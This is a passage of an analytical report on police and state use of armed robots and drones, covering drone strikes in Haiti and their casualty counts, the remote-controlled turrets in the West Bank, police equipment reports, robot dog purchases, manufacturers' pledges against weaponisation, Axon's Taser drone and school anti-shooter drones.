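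The task force has used these drones as weapons since its first months, so they are weak evidence of whether police departments that buy camera drones will later arm them. They are better evidence of how quickly armed drones can become routine once a government decides to use them. Investigators recorded 29 operations from August to October 2025 and 57 from November to late January, according to IntelliNews' *Haiti security forces killed over 1,200 people with drones in ten months*.

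The public does not know who chooses the targets. The task force combines Haitian police officers with members of the foreign company, according to Global Issues' *Haiti ramps up the fight against gangs in the capital* (2026). IntelliNews reports that it is outside the normal oversight of the National Police. The authorities have not told international bodies what the task force's mandate is, according to JURIST's *Drone strikes put Haiti civilians at risk, rights group says*. In *Haiti*, Amnesty International calls on the government to say who operates the drones and under what legal framework. The government, the police and Vectus did not answer questions from the campaign group Human Rights Watch, according to Caribbean Net Roundup.

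In Haiti, the human rights standard for police use of force applies, but outsiders can't identify the official who is supposed to apply it before each strike. In Dallas, by contrast, the public knows who gave the order, but no specific rule existed.

Several organisations have counted the dead and injured. Human Rights Watch (2026) compiled reports of attacks from organisations working in Haiti, and AP (2026) published the totals. The UN human rights office made its own count. BINUH, the UN's political office in Haiti, issues quarterly figures, as in *Gang violence in Haiti continues to spread beyond the capital* and *Haiti* (2026). Global Issues' *Haiti* (2026) gives the most recent figures, for July to September 2026.

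| Period | Who counted | People with no known gang link |
|---|---|---|
| 1 March 2025 to 21 January 2026 | Human Rights Watch, in AP | 60 killed, including 17 children; at least 49 injured |
| 1 March 2025 to 15 January 2026 | UN human rights office, in Small Wars Journal (includes helicopter gunfire) | 60 killed, including 13 children; 49 injured |
| July to September 2025 | BINUH | At least 39 killed or injured |
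| January to March 2026 | BINUH, in Small Wars Journal | 69 killed or injured, including 5 children |
| April to June 2026 | BINUH | 9 killed or injured, including 6 children |
| July to September 2026 | BINUH, in Global Issues | At least 4 killed, including 2 children; 10 injured |

Human Rights Watch also counted at least 1,243 people killed by the drones, including gang members, and another 738 injured, in 141 operations. The deadliest operation killed 57 people. An operation can involve more than one drone, which may partly explain why the reported number of strikes by the task force, more than 2,000, is so much higher than the number of operations. The UN's much larger death totals cover all armed violence, not only drone strikes. Carroll (2026), in *Haiti and Civilian Protection...or Lack thereof...November 2026*, reposts one of these totals, 4,595 deaths between January and the end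 of October 2026, most of which may not have involved drones.

The first two rows both give 60 bystanders killed, but the two counts may not be independent, because Human Rights Watch relied on reports by organisations in Haiti and the UN is one of the main organisations documenting the strikes there. The counts also differ on how many of the 60 were children. A more serious uncertainty is who the other 1,183 people in the Human Rights Watch total were. Nobody reported them as bystanders, but that does not show that they were all gang members, still less that each was about to kill someone when the drone hit. Human Rights Watch considers at least some of the strikes to be deliberate unlawful killings.

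The number of bystanders hit by drones fell after March 2026, from 69 in one quarter to 9 in the next and about 14 in the one after. The operators may have become more careful, flown fewer strikes, or struck in places where fewer people could document the results. Determining which would require the number of strikes in each quarter. Small Wars Journal's analysis describes the 69 as victims of a single attack on a gang leader's home, but the BINUH statement it quotes gives 69 as the total for the quarter.

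A person controlling a drone can still kill people who pose no danger, as a strike in Haiti shows. On 20 September 2025 the security forces sent two explosive drones to a gang leader's birthday celebration in Simon Pelé, a district of the capital, according to *Kamikaze Drone Operations* (2025), an investigation by the Haitian human rights network RNDDH. Children had gathered nearby because the gang was giving out presents. Human Rights Watch found that the explosion killed ten people who were not gang members, nine of them children aged 3 to 12, according to Peoples Dispatch's *Over 1200 killed in drone strikes in Haiti* (2026). Other death tolls differ. The UN human rights office mentions four children who were playing in the street, while a research group on organised crime counts 15 civilians, eight of them children, and dates the strike to 23 September.

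The children were at or near a party that the attackers had chosen as the target. A better camera, a perfect radio link and a working stop button would have prevented their deaths only if the operator had decided, or been told, not to attack a gathering. The risk of choosing such targets has probably grown because, according to the organised-crime researchers, gang leaders have responded to the drones by surrounding themselves with civilians.

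Mechanical control has also failed. In March 2026 a drone fell into the courtyard of a house in the Martissant district and seriously injured two girls, aged seven and nine. In August 2025 an explosive drone went off by accident at a police base and killed two officers, according to Reuters' *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes including 60 civilians* (2026). The people who prepare a robot carrying explosives are close to it when it sets out, which limits the usual argument that robots keep officers away from danger.

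The drone strikes in Haiti have received little review. Morland (2026) reports in *Hundreds killed in Haiti drone strikes, including 60 civilians* that, in February 2026, BINUH had no indication that anyone was investigating the deaths and injuries. The UN's human rights chief had already called the strikes disproportionate and probably unlawful. By August, the government had opened offices for its new judicial units for mass crimes and assigned prosecutors, but BINUH was still urging Haiti to start the first cases there.

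The organised-crime researchers found that the drones forced gang leaders to keep moving and made daylight attacks harder. BINUH said that security operations in general, not drones alone, had limited gang activity in some districts. But the organised-crime researchers also reported that, by March 2026, the drones had not led to the death or arrest of any major gang leader. Haiti also complicates the prediction that police will arm robots once criminals do. Human Rights Watch found no evidence that the gangs were using drones widely, so the state seems to have armed drones first.

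### The turret in Hebron

In September 2022 the Israeli army installed a remote-controlled turret over a checkpoint on Shuhada Street in Hebron, in the occupied West Bank. The army wanted it for dispersing crowds, a policing task, at a place where Palestinian demonstrators and soldiers had often clashed. The turret, made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, can fire stun grenades, tear gas and sponge-tipped bullets, according to AURDIP's *Israeli Army Installs Remote-control Crowd Dispersal System at Hebron Flashpoint*, a copy of a report from the Israeli newspaper Haaretz.

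Unlike the Dallas robot in 2016, the turret had a stated limit from the beginning. Vice's *Israel Deploys AI-Powered Turret in the West Bank* reports that the army said it was testing the system for "approved measures of crowd dispersal" and that this did not include live gunfire. But this was the army's own description of a trial, and the army could later change the trial's purpose. The army also described only how soldiers would use the turret, and did not say whether the mount could take a weapon that fires live rounds.

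Vice calls the turret "AI-powered" in its headline, while its article and the other reports describe a remote-controlled device. Both descriptions can be true, because software may help a soldier aim without deciding when to fire. The army's statement does not make clear how much of a crowd a soldier can see on a screen, or how he would tell a stone-thrower from someone walking home.

Weeks later the army had a similar pair of guns on a tower above Al-Aroub, a refugee camp elsewhere in the West Bank. The army again said it was testing the guns and that they fired only non-lethal ammunition. Residents said the guns had repeatedly drenched the camp in gas, according to Ynet's *Israel deploys remote-controlled robotic guns in West Bank*. One shopkeeper said people had learned to keep their doors and windows shut.

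If the residents are right, soldiers made heavy use of the guns' other munitions despite the limit on live fire. This weakly supports the view that distance makes it easier to use force. Soldiers have also fired tear gas by hand, so a fair test would compare how much gas they used at the same places before and after the guns were installed. Frequent use is more likely with a tower gun than with a bomb robot, because police have to bring the robot to a siege, while the tower gun is already pointing at the place where people live.

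### How these robots came to be armed

Only the two Texan cases began with an unarmed robot. Dallas fits the improvisation argument closely, because police armed the robot once, during a siege, and had bought it for bomb disposal. Lubbock fits only partly. Police had been equipping robots with tear gas for years, so the gas was probably an established use, but driving the robot onto the man looks like a decision made in the moment. Neither case shows a department moving step by step from routine surveillance to weapons, as function creep would require.

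The deployments in Haiti and Hebron began with a decision to use force. A law that stopped police from converting their bomb-disposal robots into weapons would have prevented the killing in Dallas, but not these two deployments. Both also involved a private company. The public record doesn't establish whether the company or the government first proposed the idea, so the companies' involvement alone doesn't show that they caused the deployments.

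The rules that might have mattered in Texas were fairly ordinary. Dallas had clearly settled who could approve force by robot, but had only partly settled what the operator must be able to see, what happens if the robot breaks down while armed, and whether anyone outside the unit examines the decision afterwards.

These cases do not show how often police use robots as weapons. The Lubbock incident might have stayed local news if nobody had filmed it, and the attack on the Dallas police headquarters must be one of many cases in which police had a robot and did not use it for force. Even a good count for the United States would be of little use for estimating the rate in other countries.

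## Records of which robots are in service and what they do

To estimate what share of police robot deployments involve using the robot as a weapon, we need a count of all deployments, armed or not. We can't get that count from news reports, which mostly cover unusual incidents. Inventories, purchase records and annual reports come closer to a full count because they include uneventful deployments, though police write most of them about themselves.

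### What Californian police report

California law requires police to report every year on equipment it classes as military, including unarmed robots and drones. For each type, a department must give the uses, complaints, audit results, cost, number held and planned purchases, according to the Los Angeles County Sheriff's Department's *2025 Annual Military Equipment Report* (2026). The required items do not include injuries or whether police used a robot to apply force.

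Some departments volunteer more than the minimum. The San Francisco Police Department's *Law Enforcement Equipment Policy 2025 Annual Report* (2026) covers injuries as well as uses, and its *AB 481 2025 Annual Report* (2026), a set of slides for the city's police commission, adds the number of drones. The Los Angeles city council ordered separate reports on the police robot dog, and the Los Angeles Police Commission's *Quadruped Unmanned Ground Vehicle Yearly Inspection Report* (2025) describes every deployment in a year. The local news site LAist found Santa Ana's police much less forthcoming.

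| Department and period | Machines | Uses | Tasks | Harm or force by robot |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| San Francisco, 2025 | 17 ground robots | 7, plus training | High-risk tactical operations, search warrants | No injuries reported |
| San Francisco, 2025 | 98 drones | About 1,122, including training | Patrol, investigations, critical incidents, planned operations | No injuries reported |
| Los Angeles, July 2024 to June 2025 | Robot dog | 4 | Searching buildings and a yard, finding and watching suspects | None described |
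| Santa Ana, May 2024 to April 2025 | 1 tactical robot | Not given separately | Not given | Not given |

All seven of San Francisco's ground deployments involved ThrowBots, small robots that an officer can toss into a room. The other models were used only for training. The drone figure is less certain because the slides give 1,122 as the total for 2025, while the full report gives it as the total for January to August. At that rate, the full-year total would be nearly 1,700. Los Angeles police flew drones more than 3,500 times in 2025, according to Audacy's *LAPD drone use increases, with 3,500+ flights in 2025*. Police in both cities use drones hundreds of times more often than they use the ground robots in the table.

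The four Los Angeles deployments give a fair idea of what a robot dog does. In September 2024, after a police shooting in North Hollywood, SWAT officers sent it through an overgrown yard and into a building to look for more suspects. It opened one door but couldn't open the next because its gripper camera had developed a fault. Officers went in with a police dog and found nobody. In December the robot searched an apartment for a man wanted over an assault with a sword, and its thermal camera picked up possible warmth under a pile of belongings. The man came out and officers arrested him. In February 2025 the operator saw a man leave a shed with a pistol and kept him in view until he fled, and police caught him later. In March the robot checked an apartment building after officers had arrested a man with a rifle.

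The incident commander and a senior officer from the department's Counter-Terrorism and Special Operations Bureau approved each of the four deployments. None of the incidents, as the department describes them, involved terrorism, so police may use even a robot under a counter-terrorism command mostly for ordinary armed suspects. The SWAT unit that operates the robot also evaluated the deployments and found that all four followed the rules. An outside reviewer might have reached the same conclusion, but might also have asked why the operator recorded the February incident with his body camera and not through the robot.

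These figures don't fit the function-creep prediction that the heaviest users of robots will ask for weapons first. San Francisco asked for weapons in 2022, yet its officers took ground robots on only seven operations in 2025. Officers were already using the robots for more than bombs by then. 48 Hills' *Cops used robots for search warrants, and now want a robot dog* (2024) describes an earlier annual report, months late, that included search warrants. But the department now plans no new ground robots unless the current ones break. One city is weak evidence, and its drones would be a better test of function creep because they fly far more often.

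### What the counts leave out

Departments can count the same activity differently. The Los Angeles sheriff's department counts a robot as used when it helps officers in an investigation or enforcement action, and it defines training separately. San Francisco includes training in its drone total. Including training can make a large difference to the total. EFF cites a Minnesota report in which 93 agencies deployed drones 1,171 times in 2020, with 506 of those deployments for training officers and none for countering terrorism.

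Santa Ana's report doesn't show how often the robot was used, because it combines the robot with armoured vehicles and a loudspeaker device in its totals of 30 military equipment deployments to "field based incidents" and 11 to community events. The San Diego Police Department's *Annual Military Equipment Report 2025* (2026) lists machines by model, with 15 entries for drones and two for small tracked robots. Such an inventory helps identify which robots are weaponisable, but it doesn't show how officers use them.

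A department can also obscure a robot's weapon by listing it in a different equipment category. San Francisco's police department lists two disruptors "attached to a robot" under explosive breaching tools rather than robots. It also told its police commission that it has no weaponised vehicles. The listing and the statement can both be accurate if officers use the disruptors only on bombs, but a reader who checked only the robot section would miss the robots' most gun-like equipment.

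Explosives aimed at a building are just as hard to classify. *Police can now legally use killer robots and they've already deployed them* (Har and Lauer, 2022) describes two sieges in Maine where police used robots to deliver charges intended for walls or doors. In Dixmont in 2018, officers tried to knock down an outside wall but brought down the roof. The man inside was shot twice after the explosion but survived, and the state later settled his lawsuit over the use of explosives. In 2020, police blew a door off a house, then shot the suspect dead when he came out firing. The state's report on the death covered only the gunfire. A count of people killed or injured by robots would probably omit both incidents, although the first charge could easily have killed someone.

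### Where robot dogs have spread

Robot dogs have spread quickly among specialist units. *A $100,000 Robot Dog Is Becoming Standard in Policing* (Kelly, 2025, reproduced by HuffPost Greece) reports that Boston Dynamics told Bloomberg more than 60 bomb squads and SWAT teams in the United States and Canada use its robot dog, Spot. According to the article, Houston has three and Las Vegas has one. Massachusetts State Police have two, which cost about $250,000 each with accessories.

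The manufacturer should know who its customers are, but it benefits if police regard the robot as normal equipment, and its figure does not show how often teams use their robots. Sixty teams are too few to call the robot "standard" when an estimated 6,000 American agencies have drones. Price is one reason for the difference, and another is that departments already have cheaper robots. Four legs are worth paying for mainly where tracks would get stuck, as Los Angeles officers expected them to in a cluttered apartment.

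In 2021, New York's police returned a leased Spot robot dog early after a public backlash over its cost and its potential for surveillance. Mayor Eric Adams brought the robot back in 2023, and the department later bought two. The police say their robots are unarmed, according to CBS News' *NYC Council member wants to ban NYPD from attempting to arm robots*, and the proposed ban would put their existing policy against arming them into law. Public opposition delayed the purchase of an unarmed robot by about two years, but we can't tell from this case whether opposition to an armed one would fade as quickly.

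The largest recent planned purchase with a detailed public record is by US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE). On 27 August 2026, ICE posted a forecast titled "Boston Dynamics SPOT Robots Procurement" in a Department of Homeland Security database. The agency planned to spend $1 million to $2 million without a competition and listed Fort Benning, an army base in Georgia, as the place of performance (The Next Web, *ICE plans to buy Boston Dynamics robot dogs without running a competition*, 2026). It said the robots were for "inspection, situational awareness, and hazard assessment" in places that could be dangerous for staff. ICE also published a market-research notice with draft specifications, which did not guarantee an order (Caldwell, *ICE explores purchasing robot dogs in enforcement tech push*, 2026).

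Within a month, on 25 September, ICE signed a purchase order for $1,304,296 with RADeCO, a Connecticut company that sells a modified Spot called Cerberus. The contract record shows that the robots were for ICE's Office of Firearms and Tactical Programs, according to *ICE buys $1.3 million in robot dogs from Connecticut company* (Wriston and Chapin, 2026). Scripps News' *New records detail ICE’s plan for four-legged robots named 'Spot'* reports that the order covers four robots with cameras, radiation and gas sensors, and a five-foot arm for looking over closets and bunk beds. Each robot cost about $326,000 with its accessories. The Next Web had used Spot's list price to estimate a fleet in the low tens, so even a forecast with a budget can be a poor guide to how many robots an agency will get.

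Nothing in the published descriptions suggests that ICE means to arm the robots. An official said they would not make arrests, according to The Daily Beast's *ICE Goes Full RoboCop With $2 Million Mechanical Mutts*. International Business Times' *Hundreds of Boston Dynamics Workers Petition to Halt $1.3 Million Spot Robot* reports that ICE said the main user will be its investigative arm, which handles cross-border crime such as smuggling tunnels, not its deportation officers. This leaves room for other uses, and ICE has not said where it will deploy the robots or how it will train their operators. A purchase record shows what an agency said it wanted. Detecting function creep would require comparing that record with a log of how officers later used the robots.

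Other federal agencies bought robots for arrests and searches from the outset. ATF, the US agency for firearms and explosives, sought software for four-legged robots that its tactical teams would use in "the execution of high-risk warrants". In *USMS Mission Critical* (2025), the U.S. Marshals Service requests ground-robot kits under the heading of apprehending fugitives. Using these robots on warrants is therefore not function creep, but it does put more unarmed robots close to armed suspects, where a crew might one day improvise a way to arm one.

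Records from outside North America are less detailed. HuffPost Greece reports that Athens has given its municipal police a robot dog. The city's social media video promotes its ability to climb stairs and send pictures from hard-to-reach places. Boston Dynamics says Italy's national police and the Dutch defence ministry use its robots. China deployed robot traffic police in 2026, but The Next Web says they can't make anyone stop. At that year's World Cup, FIFA used four robot dogs for security at the broadcast centre in Dallas and the New York-New Jersey stadium, according to FedScoop's *ICE plans for robodogs met with concern by privacy experts*. These reports show that the robots are in service, but they don't include deployment logs, so they can't be used to calculate a rate of armed use.

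### Whether robots have prevented shootings

The most direct evidence of benefit comes from Barnstable and Lubbock, where people shot at robots in positions an officer might otherwise have taken. In the February deployment in Los Angeles, officers used a robot to watch an armed man leave a shed, so they did not have to wait beside the door. The robots probably made these incidents safer for police, and perhaps for the suspects too.

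A robot that gets shot has not necessarily saved an officer from being shot. Without the robot, the commander might have sent in a drone, waited longer or kept talking from behind cover. The number of shootings that robots prevented depends on what police would have done instead, which deployment logs don't record.

Neither San Francisco's report nor the Los Angeles inspection measures whether robots reduced shootings. Two of the four Los Angeles deployments came after officers had fired, so the robot could not have prevented those shots. San Francisco's report records that an officer killed a suspect with a tactical rifle in 2025 but does not mention whether a robot was available. This matters because a fair assessment has to include sieges where police had a robot and still shot someone.

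Even with better records, such an assessment would be slow because the numbers are small. Suppose that police shoot someone in one siege out of ten, that a robot halves this risk, and that a department uses its robot in four sieges a year. The robot would then prevent one shooting every five years on average. Researchers could not distinguish that effect from chance in a single department, so they would need to pool data on sieges from many departments.

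### What 500 deployments without armed use can show

If a department logs 500 deployments and no armed use, the 95% upper bound on its rate of armed use is about 0.6% per deployment. At any higher rate, the chance of seeing no armed use in 500 deployments would be less than 5%. This calculation assumes that every deployment has the same independent probability *p* of armed use, which makes the chance of seeing none (1 − *p*)^500. The rule of three gives about the same bound by dividing 3 by the number of deployments, here 3/500.

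Even this bound is less reassuring than it looks. At a rate of 0.6%, the department should expect three armed uses in its next 500 deployments. Real logs of ground robots are also much shorter. San Francisco's seven operations and Los Angeles's four make 11 with no reported armed use, which gives an upper bound of about 24%. (The exact formula is better here, since the shortcut overstates the bound when there are so few deployments.)

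The calculation also assumes that police are equally likely to arm a robot in every deployment, when they are far more likely to do so in a siege than in a training exercise. If half of the 500 deployments were training, the bound for the rest doubles to 1.2%. If only five were sieges with an active gunman, the bound for those is about 45%. A long log with no armed deployments could therefore provide almost no evidence of what a department's commander would do in a crisis like the one in Dallas.

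*p* can also change overnight with a new policy, a new chief or a new mount, and past deployments then no longer reflect its current value. When San Francisco's supervisors first voted to allow deadly robot force in 2022, police said their dozen working ground robots had never delivered an explosive device. That record was the same the day after the vote, although officers were now much closer to having permission to use a robot that way.

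## What manufacturers have promised and what they sell

A police force that wants an armed robot needs a supplier for the machine, and usually for the weapon mount and repairs too. Several manufacturers have promised not to help. Where no law forbids arming a robot, such a promise may be the main obstacle. But a promise is easy to publish, so it matters more how the company enforces it and what the company does when an important customer asks for something the promise rules out.

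### The 2022 open letter

Boston Dynamics, Agility Robotics, ANYbotics, Clearpath Robotics, Open Robotics and Unitree Robotics published a joint letter against weaponised robots in October 2022. According to the full text in Robotics & Automation News' *Open letter*, they pledge not to weaponise their "advanced-mobility general-purpose robots" or the software that enables them, and not to support others in doing so. Without the second pledge, a manufacturer could let another firm arm its robots and still truthfully say that it had not armed them itself.

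The signatories also say in the letter that they are "not taking issue with existing technologies" that states use to defend themselves and "uphold their laws", so the exception includes police as well as armies. It is most naturally read as covering other companies' machines, so the signatories don't object to a bomb-disposal robot with a shotgun but still may not put a shotgun on their own robots. However, the letter doesn't define "general-purpose", so a signatory could design a robot specifically for armed police and argue that the pledge never applied to it.

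The means of enforcement are weak. The companies say they will review customers' intended uses "when possible" and will explore technical features that might reduce the risk. They don't specify any features or set a deadline, and they don't name anyone outside the companies who would judge a breach. Boston Dynamics goes further in its contracts. Its *An Ethical Approach to Mobile Robots in Our Communities* says the company's terms of sale prohibit customers from using its products as weapons, to enable weapons, or to harm or intimidate any person or animal.

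Sales terms like these would probably do more to deter a department that plans to arm a robot than one that improvises. A department that wanted to keep an armed Spot in service would need batteries, software updates and repairs for years, and the maker could refuse to provide them, though the letter doesn't commit anyone to doing so. A commander in the position of the Dallas police chief needs the robot to work only once, so the threat of losing a service contract is unlikely to change the commander's decision.

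Terms of sale may also not reach the eventual user. ICE bought its modified Spots from RADeCO rather than Boston Dynamics, so it has agreed to the maker's terms only if RADeCO passed them on. Second-hand sales raise the same problem. Technical safeguards would remain in the robot after resale, but they are hard to design because a robot can carry a weapon that isn't connected to its systems. Software that rejected unapproved devices at Spot's data port would not detect a gun with its own battery and radio trigger.

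The companies had a commercial reason for the pledge. They wrote that weaponised robots would damage public trust in the technology, and they blamed "a small number of people" who had publicised makeshift efforts to arm robots. This commercial interest makes the pledge more believable while factories and homes are the larger market. Boston Dynamics also testified for a Massachusetts bill against armed robots, according to the legal news site Mondaq. That testimony is better evidence of commitment than the pledge, because a company can't repeal a law when its market changes.

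### Modified robots and other makers

Buyers had already modified robots when the letter appeared. Robotics 24/7's *Major Robotics Vendors Sign Letter Denouncing Weaponizing General-Purpose Robots* notes that Spot was among the robots in videos of unauthorised changes by users. By 1 December 2022 another video was circulating of a drone dropping off a robot dog with a machine gun on its back. Michigan Tech's *Leading robotics firms say general purpose robots should not be weaponized* (2022) attributes that robot to an unnamed Chinese company. The fact that Unitree is also Chinese is no reason by itself to think it made the robot.

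Mondaq mentions in a footnote that people in the United States are selling robots equipped with flamethrowers and mounting machine guns on robot dogs, but it doesn't identify the sellers or the models. To show that the 2022 pledge had failed, someone would have to trace an armed robot to a signatory and find out what the company knew. If a private buyer added the weapon after the sale, the company has kept its pledge, even though the pledge hasn't protected people from that robot.

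Ghost Robotics, an American maker of four-legged robots, did not sign the letter. In 2021 its robot had appeared in public with a rifle mounted on it. The signatories' restraint therefore could not keep armed robot dogs off the market, because customers could buy from a company that had not signed. It could still make them more expensive or harder to find, and a police force that already owned several Spots would have to buy and learn to use a different machine. The 2021 display shows that somebody thought an armed robot might find a customer, more likely an army than a police force, but it does not show that any were sold.

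### Axon's Taser drone

After the Dallas killing, people asked Axon, formerly Taser International, about robot-mounted Tasers. Axon had an ethics board that advised it on products such as body cameras. More than a year before May 2022, it asked the board to evaluate Project Ion, a drone with a stun gun, according to The Record, a cybersecurity news site. The idea at that stage was to offer the drone to police departments. Board members quoted in Police Magazine said it was meant to disarm a person remotely so that an officer would not have to shoot.

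The board voted 8–4 against even a limited pilot. Members feared that police would misuse the drone or use more force, and that over-policed communities would be harmed most. A few weeks later, a gunman killed 19 children and two teachers at a school in Uvalde, Texas. Axon's chief executive, Rick Smith, then announced a much broader plan. Barrett (2022) describes his concept video, in which drones are stored in school ceilings, in housings that look like smoke detectors, until a trained operator flies them at an attacker.

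Barry Friedman, who had chaired the board, said he "begged" Smith not to announce the plan without consulting it. Nine of the 12 members resigned within a week, according to The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023). Smith said he had wanted to start a conversation and that Axon was "pausing work on this project", according to MPR News' *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign* (2022).

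The board's vote had not stopped Smith from going public, but the resignations led Axon to pause the project within days. The board had earlier persuaded Axon to keep facial recognition off its body cameras, but it could stop a product only when the company was willing to listen. A board can use mass resignation only once, and here it removed the people most likely to object if Axon tried again.

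Axon remained interested in drones after the pause. The Record reported the next year that Smith had announced partnerships with several drone companies in a keynote speech, and The Markup reported in September 2023 that Axon had since bought a maker of military drones. These deals do not prove that the Taser drone would return, since Axon could also make money from drones that only carry cameras. The company does not appear to have announced a launch or a cancellation, and press accounts from 2026 still describe the project as halted.

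In 2022, EFF applied its function-creep argument to Axon's drone, warning that police would soon use the drone against vandals and petty thieves. (One of EFF's directors sat on Axon's board in a personal capacity, so EFF's criticism and the board's are not wholly independent.) Nobody has been able to test that warning on Axon's drone, but another company's product may now provide a test.

### Campus Guardian Angel

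Mithril Defense, a company founded in Austin, Texas, in 2023, sells schools a system called Campus Guardian Angel. Its drones wait in boxes on the school's walls or ceilings. In a shooting, they are supposed to confuse the attacker with sirens, strobe lights and pepper gel. CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* reports that a drone can also ram the attacker at 60 mph (97 km/h) as a last resort. Because the drones can ram people, the system is armed as sold, even without the gel.

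Florida paid $557,000 for a pilot at three schools and has approved another $564,000 for the following year, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Schools are adding pepper-spraying drones to help combat active shooters* (2026). Georgia set aside about $550,000 for five schools. The Current (2026) reports that Forsyth Central High School, one of the five the state first selected, will not take part. A charter school in Colorado is paying for its own system.

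Deltona High School in Florida, which has about 1,800 students, was the first school to install the drones. It has 13 boxes with three drones each, in places such as the auditorium, the cafeteria and some classrooms. Tampa Bay 28's *Thousands of Florida students head back to school with drones on campus* quotes a company representative as saying that the pilot programme was never meant to protect the entire school.

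The pilots sit in Austin, more than 1,000 miles away. A teacher or another member of staff raises the alarm with an app or a panic button, and the team looks for the attacker through the school's security cameras and the drones' cameras. Straight Arrow's *Company wants to deploy drones to stop school shootings* describes a team in which one person tracks the suspect, another picks the best camera views, and several talk to teachers and police. A tactical commander, usually someone with hostage-rescue experience in special forces or a SWAT team, is also in the room. The pilots include competitive drone racers, some as young as 18, according to Jacobs in *Florida school to deploy security drones designed to stop school shooters mid-attack*.

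It is much less clear who authorises force. According to Police1's *Could drones stop a school shooter?*, Mithril's chief executive, Justin Marston, has said that the company will ask local police for permission but won't wait for it in an emergency. The company aims to launch within five seconds of an alert, reach the attacker within 15 and incapacitate him within 60. Almost any use on that timetable would be an emergency, so the company would rarely wait for permission. In practice, private employees in another state would make the decision, whereas in Dallas a police chief gave the order.

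Not all school officials have agreed to this arrangement. Broward County's school district, which is due to receive 42 of the drones, told reporters it had not authorised any specific capability, including pepper spray. Diario Las Américas' *Broward proyecta usar drones para responder a ataques armados en escuelas* reported in August 2026 that the district had yet to decide how the drones would be activated and who would be responsible if the team attacked the wrong person.

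Curtis Lavarello, a school security consultant, told The Philadelphia Inquirer that a drone pilot might hit a fleeing student or mistake a police officer for the gunman. EFF adds that a gunman who shoots at a drone may hit people running away behind it. Marston accepts that bystanders could be hurt.

His case for the drones is that most of the shooting happens in the first 120 seconds, before police can usually arrive. In Uvalde, officers waited more than an hour even after they had arrived. If a drone made a gunman look away for ten seconds, some children might get out of the room. The case for a remote weapon is stronger here than in most police sieges, where commanders can often wait. But the drone has to reach the gunman, and *Drones to Stop School Shootings* (Blad, 2026) notes that the drones can break some windows but can't get through closed doors or windows coated with ballistic film.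 A school that responds well to an alarm will have shut and locked many of its doors.

The company has tried the drones only in simulations and demonstrations, so there is no evidence yet from a real attack to settle the matter. In one demonstration in October 2026, two drones circled a dummy before an officer came in. The rollout has also been slow. The Texas Tribune reported that Florida's three schools were expected to go live by the end of March 2026, but Deltona did not begin using its system until that autumn. In mid-October, at least five of the participating schools in Florida and Georgia still did not have an operational system. No results from either state's pilot appear to have been published since.

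Florida plans to review violent incidents and response times, and to ask students, parents and staff whether they feel safer. These measures won't show whether the drones save lives, because shootings are so rare at any one school. Education Week counted 13 school shootings with injuries or deaths in the United States by late May 2026, a rate of about 33 a year. If the country has roughly 100,000 schools and all are at equal risk, the nine schools with drones would together average one shooting in about 300 years. The state could learn more by counting false alarms and accidental launches, and by running unannounced drills in which some of the people in the corridor are students or plain-clothes officers.

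The pilots could also show whether the drones spread to other uses. Company leaders told the Wall Street Journal that the drones would launch only for active shooters, according to Jacobs. Marston gave The Philadelphia Inquirer a wider rule, saying that the drones would not break up a fight but could respond if one of the students pulled a knife. Police1 reports that the company is developing versions for workplaces and places of worship, and that it doesn't plan to fit lethal weapons. That describes the company's present intentions, which is a weaker commitment than even the one in the 2022 letter.

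This example gives the strongest support so far to the idea that vendors create demand for armed robots. Marston says he thought of the product after watching small drones attack soldiers in Ukraine, and state legislators then paid for schools to try it. But the buyers are schools, and a sheriff who praises the drones in a school has not yet bought any for his deputies.

### Skydio's change of position

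Skydio, the largest American drone maker, sells to police forces, the US military and power companies. In its *Engagement and Responsible Use Principles*, published in July 2020, the company promised, "We will not put weapons on our drones". It also promised to oppose fully autonomous lethal weapons.

In June 2025 American soldiers in Germany dropped live grenades from a Skydio drone, using a release mechanism they had 3D-printed (DroneXL, *Skydio CEO Walks Back A No-Weapons Promise On Decoder*, 2026). DroneXL calls this exactly what Skydio had said it would not do. That seems slightly too strong, because Skydio had promised not to put weapons on its drones, and here the customer did. Unlike the 2022 letter, that promise did not commit Skydio to withholding support from others who armed its products.

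A year later, Skydio's chief executive, Adam Bry, said in a podcast interview with The Verge (*Skydio CEO Adam Bry on why Silicon Valley shouldn’t draw red lines*) that the company had "gotten some things wrong". Its earlier statements had led people inside and outside Skydio to believe that it would stop the military from arming its drones. Some employees wanted to shut down the Army's grenade experiments, but Bry thought that this was not Skydio's decision to make. The promise was still on Skydio's website that month, according to DroneXL.

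Bry was answering a question about soldiers. He didn't say that Skydio would arm police drones or help a police force to do so, and he didn't withdraw the company's opposition to fully autonomous weapons. In June 2026 EFF took his remarks to mean that Skydio would not restrict what any customer does with its drones. That goes beyond what he said, although his reasons would be hard to apply only to the military.

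One of those reasons is what Bry calls adverse selection. If Skydio bans weapons in its terms of service, the US military will probably obey the ban or buy something else, while terrorists will ignore it. The ban therefore restrains only the customers he trusts. This argument is sound for terrorists but weak against restrictions on police. Police tend to follow the contracts they sign, so a ban would achieve what people who want police drones to stay unarmed are seeking.

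Bry also argues that people accountable to elected leaders, not engineers in Silicon Valley, should make decisions about life and death. He notes that city councils have to approve Skydio's police contracts and that residents can object. His argument has some force, because nobody elected the company to set policing policy. But a council that approves a camera drone for emergency calls has not approved a weapon that an officer might add later. Dallas, for example, had approved the purchase of a robot for bomb disposal, and police later used it to kill a gunman.

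### Promises that a company can withdraw

EFF's main reply to the companies is that suppliers' ethics now do more than laws to determine whether American police arm their drones. A supplier can change its mind without a vote or a hearing, as Skydio did in an interview six years after its promise. It sold consumer drones in 2020, but by April 2026 it was advertising a $50 million contract to supply the US Army with 3,000 drones (Skydio, 2026).

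Money may not be the only reason Skydio changed its position. Bry says that military sales are growing but are a shrinking share of the business, and his argument about accountability may well be sincere. DroneXL fairly calls the argument both defensible and self-serving. Whatever Skydio's motive, the effect on a city that relied on its promise is the same.

Public promises have some effect while they last. They give employees, customers and journalists something to quote when a company starts to move away from them, and a company that depends on scarce engineers can't completely ignore its staff. Hundreds of Boston Dynamics workers petitioned against the sale of Spots to ICE, although those robots were unarmed. But internal objections failed at Skydio, and Axon's advisers got their way only after they resigned.

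Residents are in a weaker position than their police force because their council, rather than they themselves, signs the contract with the drone maker. The council could use that contract to make the maker promise not to provide weapon mounts or support armed use, and could make the police department accept the same limit. The maker would then need the council's consent to drop the promise, at least until the contract ran out.

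## Domestic rules on arming police robots

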